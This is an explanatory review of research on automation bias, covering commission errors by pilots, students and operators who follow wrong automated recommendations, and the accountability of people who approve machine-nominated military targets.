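# Commission errors, felt accountability and moral buffering in approving automated recommendations

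## What is a commission error, and what does approving a recommendation involve?

A commission error is a mistake a person makes by acting on a machine's wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, a navigation aid with an outdated map instructs a driver in an unfamiliar town to turn right. The driver follows the instruction and heads the wrong way down a one-way street, despite a no-entry sign in plain view at the corner. Researchers study such errors in cockpits, hospitals and military headquarters, where a person's approval is often the last check before harm.

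Real incidents are seldom clear examples of commission errors. In southern Poland, staff of the national road agency checked local complaints and found that a navigation app could suggest a U-turn on an expressway to drivers who had missed their exit, according to Interia's *Absurd na S1. Kierowcy jadą pod prąd bo słuchają nawigacji. GDDKiA ostrzega*. On four occasions in the road's first nine months, drivers turned round in front of its tunnels and drove against the traffic. The agency treats the app as a possible cause, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. In England, a man who drove the wrong way down a main road in West Sussex said that he had been following a satnav instruction to turn left. Police said that he had followed the instruction incorrectly and ignored clear road signs, as reported by Burrows (2025) in *Ban for driver who went wrong way down A24*. If the police were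 right, the recommendation may have been sound, and his mistake was not a commission error.

Automation bias, the habit behind many commission errors, is using a machine's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly, for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The narrower sense is useful because it separates how a person decides from how the decision turns out. A driver who follows the map and never looks at the signs shows automation bias on every trip, including the many trips on which the map is right.

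The same habit can produce an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a driver who died in 2016 in the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The system had failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

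Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error only if evidence against it was available. If the town had made the street one-way that morning and put up no sign, the driver would still have gone the wrong way, but no amount of care at the corner would have helped, and the fault would lie with the aid and the town. The evidence only has to be available, not noticed. A driver who never looks at the sign and a driver who sees it but trusts the map instead both make a commission error, for different reasons.

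### Alerts and recommendations

Many aids have both an alert function and a recommendation function. The alert function draws a person's attention to a condition, such as low fuel or a car in the blind spot. The recommendation function proposes a specific action, such as turning right, giving a particular drug or striking a particular building.

An alert can fail to sound when something is wrong, and a person who relies on its silence then makes an omission error. It can also sound when nothing is wrong. Usually the person just makes a needless check, though these checks add up. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, notes in its review of research on humans that false alarms often lead to disuse, where people neglect an aid that would have helped them.

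Commission errors belong to the recommendation function because only a recommendation proposes a specific wrong action that someone can carry out simply by agreeing. The distinction is less clear when an alert has a single prescribed response. If a crew's procedure for an engine fire is to shut the engine down, a false fire warning works as a recommendation to shut down a healthy engine. A crew that does so despite contrary readings from the other instruments has made a commission error.

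Alerts and recommendations also leave the person with different work. After an alert alone, the person still has to find out what is happening and choose what to do, and they look at the evidence in the process. With a recommendation, that work seems to be done already. Verification, which means checking the recommendation against other evidence before acting on it, becomes an extra step that a busy person can skip without feeling that anything is missing.

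### What a reviewer can get right or wrong

A reviewer is the person who must approve or reject an automated recommendation. Reviewers can sometimes ask for more information, but that only postpones the choice. The recommendation is either right or wrong, so a review has four possible outcomes.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct action | Commission error, if available evidence contradicted the recommendation |
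| **Reviewer rejects** | Good advice wasted | Machine's error caught |

Researchers call the tendency to reject good advice from an algorithm "algorithm aversion". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes people who distrust an algorithm and prefer their own, often worse, intuition even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. The review still concludes that automation bias is often more dangerous than algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives one reason why automation bias gets more attention: AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures.

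A study that covers only wrong recommendations leaves out most of an aid's effect. Suppose a person working alone decides 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, with the errors spread evenly. An aid then makes recommendations on the same cases, 950 right and 50 wrong. The person reviews them, accepting 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and rejecting 20 of the 950 right ones. On the 50 cases where the aid was wrong, the person's error rate has tripled, from 20% to 60%, but total errors across all 1,000 cases have fallen from 200 to 50.

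The general form is short. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer's overall error rate is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*

and the aid reduces errors as long as this figure stays below the unaided error rate. If the reviewer in the example went on accepting and rejecting at the same rates, the aid would remain worth having until about 31% of its recommendations were wrong. This counts every error as equally bad, which is a poor assumption in medicine or war. Wrongly approving a strike can kill people who posed no threat, while wrongly rejecting one can leave an attacker free to act. Anyone who wants to compare the two has to decide how much each matters.

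In the example, the aid alone would also have made 50 errors. The reviewer caught 20 of its mistakes but rejected 20 pieces of good advice, so the review changed which cases went wrong but not how many. An aid can therefore be a large improvement on an unaided person even when the person adds little as a check on it. The total error rate is the better measure for judging the aid, but *c*, the share of the aid's mistakes that get through, matters most for judging the reviewer as a safeguard. The reviewer's *r* also matters because it shows how much good advice is rejected in the process.

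Even *c* needs a baseline, because the unaided person would have got 10 of the 50 cases in the example wrong anyway. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers can record the person's own answer first, then show the machine's output and count how often a wrong output leads the person to change a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, takes this measure from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. The method may understate how often people follow wrong advice when they see it first, because research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer itself reduces over-reliance.

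### Who answers for the decision

When a wrong recommendation leads to harm, "responsible" can mean several things. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome through one's conduct, and many parties can share it. For example, the driver turned the wheel, and a company left an error in its map. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's decisions to someone else, such as a supervisor or an inquiry. Felt accountability is a person's own sense of being answerable, whether or not anyone holds them to account. Legal liability is exposure to legal punishment or a claim for damages.

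The law tends to hold drivers responsible for what they do on the road. Which? Trusted Traders' *How to use your sat nav legally and safely*, a British consumer guide, warns that poor guidance is no defence for going the wrong way down a one-way street. Kahn and colleagues observe that Americans also often hold drivers responsible for crashes, but that blame often falls on the software when an autonomous vehicle is involved. Responsibility is less settled in medicine. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) asks whether a clinician is responsible for accepting a recommendation without adequate scrutiny, and finds that the European Union's AI Act does not resolve how responsibility is divided between clinician and machine.

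Being liable for a decision is different from feeling answerable for it. A driver can be liable for a wrong turn without having felt answerable when making it. A conscientious nurse can feel fully answerable even for a decision that nobody will ever examine. Because a court assigns liability after the event, the prospect of liability can prevent a wrong turn only if it affects what the driver does before turning.

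### How a machine nomination reaches a human approver

In military use, the recommendation may be a machine nomination, meaning a person, object or place that software proposes as a target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the process in a US military system whose main software contractor is Palantir. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and mark a possible target with a yellow box on a user's screen. Human analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the label. A user can then select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same system. Formal doctrine adds other steps. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs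 of Staff divides targeting into six phases and places the commander's decision fourth, after the staff have set objectives, developed and prioritised targets, and analysed the means of attack.

How much an approver does depends on where human judgment enters the process. The IDF, Israel's military, states that a trained analyst must always identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. Its regulations do not permit technology to identify targets in place of people. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, relays media accounts in which an AI system known as Gospel produces the target and the analyst only confirms it before it goes to a commander. An analyst who identifies a target has to assemble the evidence for it, while one who only confirms it starts from the machine's answer.

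Militaries offer human approval as the safeguard because they expect people to supply what the software lacks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued in 2026 that humans and machines each make mistakes when working alone. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley wants the machine to process data quickly and a person to add context and legal intent, to "drastically reduce the errors". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war against Iran, assuring the public in March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

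Stanley's argument is reasonable if the person judges independently enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A reviewer who accepts every nomination fits Cooper's description and catches none of the machine's errors. The pace of work makes this a practical concern. Stanley said that the military had used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, though that total does not separate machine nominations from targets that people found. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that what matters is that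 the people who command and carry out strikes still exercise "appropriate human judgment" when they use force, a standard that a signature alone would not meet.

Three claims bear on whether an approver can meet that standard:

- People follow wrong prompts even when the evidence against them is available, a claim that researchers have tested with pilots in flight simulators.
- Holding people accountable for their decisions reduces these errors.
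- An interface can weaken the sense of responsibility of those who approve lethal force, by creating what the engineer Mary Cummings calls a moral buffer between them and the harm.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If people check recommendations more carefully when they feel accountable, an interface that weakens that feeling should lead them to approve more wrong recommendations. If feeling accountable makes no difference to checking, a moral buffer could still be ethically objectionable, but removing it would not make strikes more accurate.

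## What did the flight experiments find?

Investigators can seldom tell from a real incident whether someone made a commission error. Experimenters can identify these errors more clearly in a flight simulator, because they can program the automation to give a false message at a chosen moment while keeping the other instruments accurate. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran several such experiments in the 1990s with colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, first with pilots and later with students.

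### Shutting down the wrong engine

US accident investigators had named improper use of checklists as a factor in several crashes, and an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items looked like a remedy. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), an early experiment, examined whether it might create new problems. Crews faced an engine shutdown in a simulator, using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. One electronic version sensed the state of the aircraft's systems, so a crew could take an item's status from the list without looking at the instrument.

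Seventy-five percent of the crews with this self-sensing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with paper. If the paper group is the baseline, the new device accounts for about two-thirds of the errors that crews made with it. The trade publication Aviation Today later printed both percentages without the number of crews. Simulator studies with full crews tend to be small, so the gap is better evidence that the device increased errors than of how much it increased them.

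The three researchers concluded that asking crews to carry out the steps from memory could discourage them from gathering information, just as computers could, because it also makes the procedure more automatic. A pilot working through memorised steps can act without checking the instruments.

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two other researchers published an experiment with 25 professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the screen that reports faults to the crew falsely announced an engine fire. This was in effect a recommendation to shut down a healthy engine. No other indicator showed a fire, and before the flights the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were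 available.

Every pilot who saw the false fire message shut the engine down, according to Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA review whose lead author had also led the experiment. Aviation Today wrote "virtually all". In a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer not to shut the engine down. These answers weaken the defence that a needless shutdown is less dangerous than leaving an engine burning. The pilots answered in calmer conditions than those in which they had acted, but their answers show that they knew the rule they had broken.

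Many of the pilots seem to have believed that other signs had confirmed the fire. When they described their decision afterwards, 67% remembered at least one such sign that had not been there. Mosier's group called this "phantom memory" and found it again in a 2001 study that included two-person crews. Two crews in that study left the engine running, and Mosier and colleagues note that these crews knew, and reported, that no other indicators were present.

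Because of the false memories, asking people whether they verified a recommendation is an unreliable way to find out. A pilot with a phantom memory would sincerely say that the other instruments had confirmed the fire. A recording of the instruments would show that the answer was wrong, but not why. The pilot might have misread the instruments during the flight, or never looked at them and filled in the gap later. The researchers asked their questions after the decision, so the answers cannot show which happened.

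The same pilots also made omission errors, missing about 55% of the failures that the automation did not announce. Comparing this figure with the result for the fire message does not show that pilots are more prone to commission errors, because the commission result rests on a single false event. An engine fire is also among the most urgent things a cockpit display can announce, and pilots train to respond to it quickly. They might have been more doubtful of a false message about something less alarming. The experimenters also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference to the errors.

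### How often people follow a wrong directive

Estimating a rate requires several wrong prompts for each person. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used a simpler task that allowed this. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes the same experiment in detail.

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each worked alone at a computer with a screen divided into four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. Another showed the aircraft crossing a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons at each waypoint, depending on its colour. A third part held four gauges, and the student had to respond whenever a reading entered a red zone. For half the students, the fourth part showed messages from an automated monitoring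 aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The other half had no aid.

The 100 events were spread over eight runs of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. For another six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, which gave each student six chances to make a commission error. Skitka therefore puts the aid's reliability at 94% for announcing events, 94% for its directives, and 88% across all events.

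The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so a student who noticed a conflict between the aid and a gauge had no reason to doubt the gauge. This makes the result easier to interpret than most failures outside a laboratory, where the other instruments may be faulty too.

Students with the aid nonetheless followed the wrong directive 3.92 times out of 6 on average, a rate of 65%. On average, they guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, which was lower than the true figure, so their errors did not come from thinking the aid was flawless. A second experiment by Skitka's group, using the same task with 144 other students, produced a similar average of 3.25 out of 6.

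An average of 65% could mean that everyone follows about two wrong directives in three, or that some people follow nearly all of them and others very few. The results were closer to the second pattern. Skitka reports the spread for 39 students:

| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Number of students |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 |

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) makes the result sound more uniform than it was. It reports that 39 out of 40 subjects committed commission errors, and describes this as meaning that they "almost always followed incorrect automated directives". In fact, 38 of the 39 students followed a wrong directive at least once, but only the 18 who followed five or six came close to "almost always". Ten students followed two or fewer, with the same aid and instructions.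 The error was therefore common but far from inevitable, and it makes sense to ask what the more careful students did differently.

The 65% figure can have no unaided baseline, because students without the aid received no directives that they could wrongly follow. The figure also comes from beginners, who had two five-minute practice runs and faced no serious consequences for pressing a wrong button. The 1998 experiment is good evidence that professional experience does not eliminate commission errors, but it does not show that pilots would make them at the students' rate.

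### What the aid gained and what it cost

Omission errors do allow a direct comparison, because both groups faced the same six events without a prompt from an aid. Having an aid made students much more likely to miss these events. Those with one missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for those without.

The unaided group's near-perfect result is partly due to lenient scoring. On these six events, any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. On the other 88 events, only correct responses counted, and the unaided students scored 82%. The lenient rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them.

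The abstract of the 1999 article states that participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true of the six unannounced events but not of the task as a whole. Across all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses on average, against 83.68 for students without it. The difference was modest but statistically significant. Breaking the two totals down shows where it came from:

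| Type of event | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Effect of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid was silent (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive (6) | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the totals, the scores on the 88 events and the average numbers of errors, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction. The "about 6" doesn't really test the unaided students. For example, when the aid falsely announced that a gauge was in the red, the right response was to do nothing, and a student who never saw the announcement had no reason to do anything else.

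The aid was worth having because it was right so often, but the students added very little to it. Someone who always followed it would have scored 88 out of 100, and the students averaged less than one event better. They correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but got about five of the other 88 wrong. The imaginary reviewer in the previous section had the same problem. The aid also did not free the students to track better with the joystick than the other group did, and they rated the task as equally difficult.

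These figures also give a rough idea of how unreliable the aid could have become before the students would have done better without it. It added about 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and cost about 0.516 for each event on which it failed. Let *f* be the share of events on which it fails, with silence and wrong directives equally common. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, gains and losses would cancel when

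0.127(1 − *f*) = 0.516*f*

which gives an *f* of about 0.20. The actual share was 0.12. In practice people would probably not go on behaving in the same way, since operators tend to adjust their trust to a system's performance, as the research that Mosier and colleagues review shows. The calculation also counts every event as equally important.

Skitka's discussion of the experiment gives students with the aid an accuracy of 65% on the six unannounced events, but the correct figure is almost certainly 59%. That corresponds to missing 2.44 of the six events, and the scores in the table add up to the reported total of 88.67 only if students missed that many. It also matches the 41% error rate that Aviation Today took from the published article. The 65% may come from the results for commission errors, where it is the students' error rate.

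### Being told what is happening and being told what to do

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared pilots' performance with an unaided baseline. Neither the false fire message nor the student task could provide such a baseline for commission errors. They also separated describing a problem from prescribing a response, which the earlier aids had combined.

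Each of their 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft ran into icing. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which gave information about the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which showed what action to take. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was in use.

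Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. This is the strongest evidence in the series that wrong advice itself does harm. If the pilots had gained nothing from the faulty aid, they would have done about as well as the unaided group. Their worse performance suggests that the aid led them away from responses they would otherwise have got right.

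Wrong information did the most harm when the display gave it as a command, which would be expected if having to work out a response leads people to look at the evidence. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. Their caution is appropriate because the comparison between the two displays had only nine pilots in each group.

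Wrong information was also particularly harmful in unfamiliar icing. This weakens the hope that human knowledge will make up for a machine's mistakes, because people have most reason to want advice in conditions they do not know well, where they are also least able to tell that it is bad.

Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had to act under time pressure, but people also lean towards a machine's answer when they are comparing plans. Mosier and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Layton, Smith and McCoy gave pilots a graphical tool for flight planning. When the computer made a suggestion early in their evaluation of a problem, the pilots leaned towards it, even where the computer's inadequate model of the situation had produced a poor and potentially harmful plan. In a 2015 study by Dorneich and colleagues, airline pilots under high workload tended to choose the plan the system ranked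 first, although information was missing and a better plan was available.

In some of those cases the pilots did not notice that the system had failed to consider critical information. Such omissions are harder to catch than the errors the students faced, because the students could see a gauge on the screen that contradicted the directive, while the pilots had to rely on their own knowledge to recognize what the plan was missing. Experiments with gauges that are always right may therefore overstate how well people would catch a machine's mistakes when nothing on the display contradicts the machine.

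## Why do people follow a wrong prompt when the evidence against it is available?

A person can act on a wrong recommendation in at least three ways. They may never look at the evidence against it. They may look at the evidence and understand it but give more weight to the recommendation. Or they may look at the right instrument without taking in its reading, as a driver can check a mirror and still pull out in front of a motorcycle.

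Counting errors cannot separate these explanations, and neither can the pilots' false memories of signs of fire. The explanations do make different predictions about what researchers should find:

| Explanation | Record of the person's checks | What the person can report straight afterwards | Effect of putting the evidence in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Incomplete | Little about the contrary evidence | Most errors disappear |
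| Discounting | Complete | The contrary evidence, correctly | Errors continue |
| Looking without seeing | Complete | Missing or false details | Errors fall only if the person pays attention |

The reason people follow a wrong prompt affects what would help. Making a gauge more prominent helps someone who never looks at it, but does little for someone who reads it correctly and believes the computer anyway.

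### Putting the evidence in plain view

Skitka and her colleagues tried to distinguish failing to look at contrary evidence from discounting it. They ran three studies using written scenarios, each with different students. In every scenario, a computer and a set of traditional gauges disagreed. The researchers made sure the students understood what each source recommended and told them how often each was right. The students didn't have to search for evidence, so a remaining preference for the computer would suggest that they were discounting the gauges.

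In one study, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of three reliability levels for the computer, the same three for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges.

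The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was.

Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so opposite preferences cancelled out in the near-zero average, but these preferences were not necessarily strong. Students would get one of these scores if they always followed the more reliable source and always chose the same source when the two were equally reliable. There were 6 such ties in the 18 choices, and 6/18 is 0.33. Many students may therefore have favoured the computer or the gauges only when they had no better reason to choose.

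The averages in the other two studies were also close to zero, at −0.01 for 69 students who imagined a car with engine trouble and 0.04 for 61 who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had probably failed to check the other instruments, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Skitka compared only two explanations, so the results don't rule out that people look at the evidence without taking it in. The students also had time to think and were told how reliable each source was, and a reviewer at work seldom has either advantage. Someone who weighs two percentages sensibly on paper might still discount a gauge when busy and unsure how far to trust it.

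### A preference for acting

In the airliner scenario, both sources recommended turning off an engine. In the car and reactor scenarios, the students chose between acting and doing nothing. For half the students, the computer recommended action while the gauges showed no problem, and for the other half this was reversed.

Here the students did show a preference for acting. In the reactor study, they chose an emergency shutdown about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it (average score 0.36) and 69% of the time when the gauges indicated it (−0.38). The preference was stronger when they read that failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity. In the car study, students leaned towards stopping the car in a safe neighbourhood, even if the less reliable source recommended it. The preference disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous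 part of town.

In Skitka's joystick experiment, students followed 65% of wrong directives. The aid told them to press a button, while the gauges usually called for no action or a different button. Some of the errors may also have occurred because students were quick to press something, whatever the source of the prompt. Skitka raised this possibility and called for tests in more realistic settings.

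A preference for acting is especially harmful when the action can't be undone, as with a strike on the wrong house. If a reviewer instead wrongly rejects a proposed strike, better evidence may still lead to a correct decision later, though sometimes the opportunity will have passed.

The scenarios do not show that people would lean towards acting in such a case. Stopping a car and shutting down a reactor are cautious actions, and people can restart both. The students may have been avoiding the worst outcome they could imagine, which would also explain why they no longer leaned towards stopping when the neighbourhood was dangerous. If so, the prospect of killing the wrong person would make a reviewer hold back. A vivid warning of an imminent attack could have the opposite effect, because refusing would then seem more dangerous, even if the warning came from a weak source.

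### What operators had checked

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied more directly what people look at. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause. The readings needed to check this diagnosis stayed hidden until participants clicked on them. The computer logged the clicks, so the researchers could see whether a participant had opened all the necessary readings.

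Early results suggested that people follow a wrong prompt because they do not check the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two studies from 2008 in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings made the error.

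*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, is the study with the higher figure and had 24 participants. During training, some of them experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the missed faults watched more closely for unannounced faults and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. People seem to become wary of the function that failed but keep trusting the others.

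Manzey and colleagues then found many people who had checked and still made the error. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with an aid and 14 worked without one. The experimenters warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students, or 43%, accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, which gives a baseline for commission errors that the joystick experiment could not provide.

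Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

In the Berlin experiment, operators followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when the aid only named the fault as when it also recommended the response or carried it out. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, by contrast, found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. The results may differ because all three Berlin aids gave the operator a finished diagnosis, which already determined the repair. The Berlin groups also had only 14 students each, too few to detect a moderate difference.

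In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, had not opened all necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
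| Of these, had opened all necessary readings | 11 | 5 |

Four of the five students in the bottom right cell could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have supported the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

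The three false memories resemble those of the pilots, but here the log shows that the students had opened the reading. Their memories might still have changed between the decision and the questions, though there was little time for that. Only one of the 11 errors was a clear case of discounting. These are small numbers from students supervising an invented system, but they are the most direct evidence on the three explanations. They suggest that not looking at the evidence and looking at it without taking it in each cause many commission errors, and that knowingly overruling it is rarer.

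In the second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis accepted the one at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier. Students who had seen an early failure also opened more of the necessary readings, but in the longer sessions they opened 97%, compared with 92% for the others. That gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in errors, so the early failure may also have made them read more attentively.

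### Trust and handing over responsibility

These experiments describe what people do with the evidence, but not why they are content with a brief look or none at all. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two accounts of the cause. On the heuristic account, people use the machine's answer as a shortcut to save mental effort. On the overtrust account, they trust the machine more than its performance justifies. Overtrust could explain why someone sees contrary evidence and still follows the machine, whereas a shortcut mainly explains why they never examine the evidence.

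The three researchers call automation bias "weak" when people follow a machine without consulting the evidence against it, and "strong" when they follow it despite being aware of that evidence. They treat the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference to the machine. The Berlin students who opened a reading but failed to absorb it do not fit either category well. They were not negligent in the obvious sense, since they consulted the evidence, but they did not knowingly defer to the aid either.

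The Delft paper describes some evidence for overtrust from Dzindolet and colleagues. Most of their participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining a machine's weaknesses can apparently make them seem under control.

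The joystick experiment is harder to explain by overtrust, because on average the students underestimated the aid. Trust still seems to have played a part, since students who believed the aid made them more accurate tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.59.

The text and table in Skitka's report contradict each other on a related result. According to the text, students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In the table, the more often students thought the aid had given a wrong directive, the fewer commission errors they made (a correlation of −0.44). The table is probably correct, because it agrees with the 0.59 result. The text may be based on misreading a high estimate of the aid's failures as a high estimate of its reliability.

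The strongest correlation in the table, 0.66, is between commission errors and agreement that the aid allowed the student to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. With only 39 students, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.8. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The students answered after the task, so some may have realised that they had been following the aid and described their behaviour accordingly. Students may also have taken off-loading responsibility for a gauge to mean that they stopped watching it, rather than that they felt less answerable for the result.

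*Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, avoids part of this problem because some participants described their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The task was to check whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. The accuracy of the AI's first few suggestions made no meaningful difference, so a little experience may not easily change these attitudes.

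Following a machine against one's own judgment is not necessarily a bias, however. The Delft researchers cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts switched from their own estimate to a conflicting one from the AI. Switching replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times and improved the answer 29 times. The experts may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a tool with a good record.

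Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its score for such an applicant because it has usually been right. The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The pathology result is less convincing, since chance alone could easily produce a gap between 38 and 29. Even well-placed trust will sometimes lead a person to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

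A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, also described in the Delft paper, gives better evidence of undue deference. Players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's record. Among those who thought the stranger was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

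### When is it reasonable not to check?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that people who rarely check a very reliable machine may be behaving rationally. An operator who is attending to one instrument can't attend to the others, and even an ideal operator will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove that someone checked too little. To prove this, researchers have to compare how often the person checked with the best possible rate for the task.

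Manzey and colleagues based their measure on this idea, working out in advance which readings an operator needed for each fault. This provides a standard for how thorough a check should be. How often a check is worth making is a separate matter, which depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the harm from acting on it, and *k* the cost of checking. If a check does nothing except catch errors, it is worth making when

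*pdL* > *k*

Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from a wrong action is more than 125 times the burden of a check. The joystick students lost almost nothing by pressing a wrong button, so some of them may have been right to keep watching the moving target. A strike that kills the wrong person does far more than 125 times the harm of a few minutes' work, although any danger from delay also counts against checking. If people look out of habit without seeing, and catch only 10% of errors, the harm must be more than 1,000 times the burden for a check to be worthwhile.

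Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, which fits Moray's argument. But competing tasks cannot be the whole cause, because Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as interpreting heart recordings with a computer's help.

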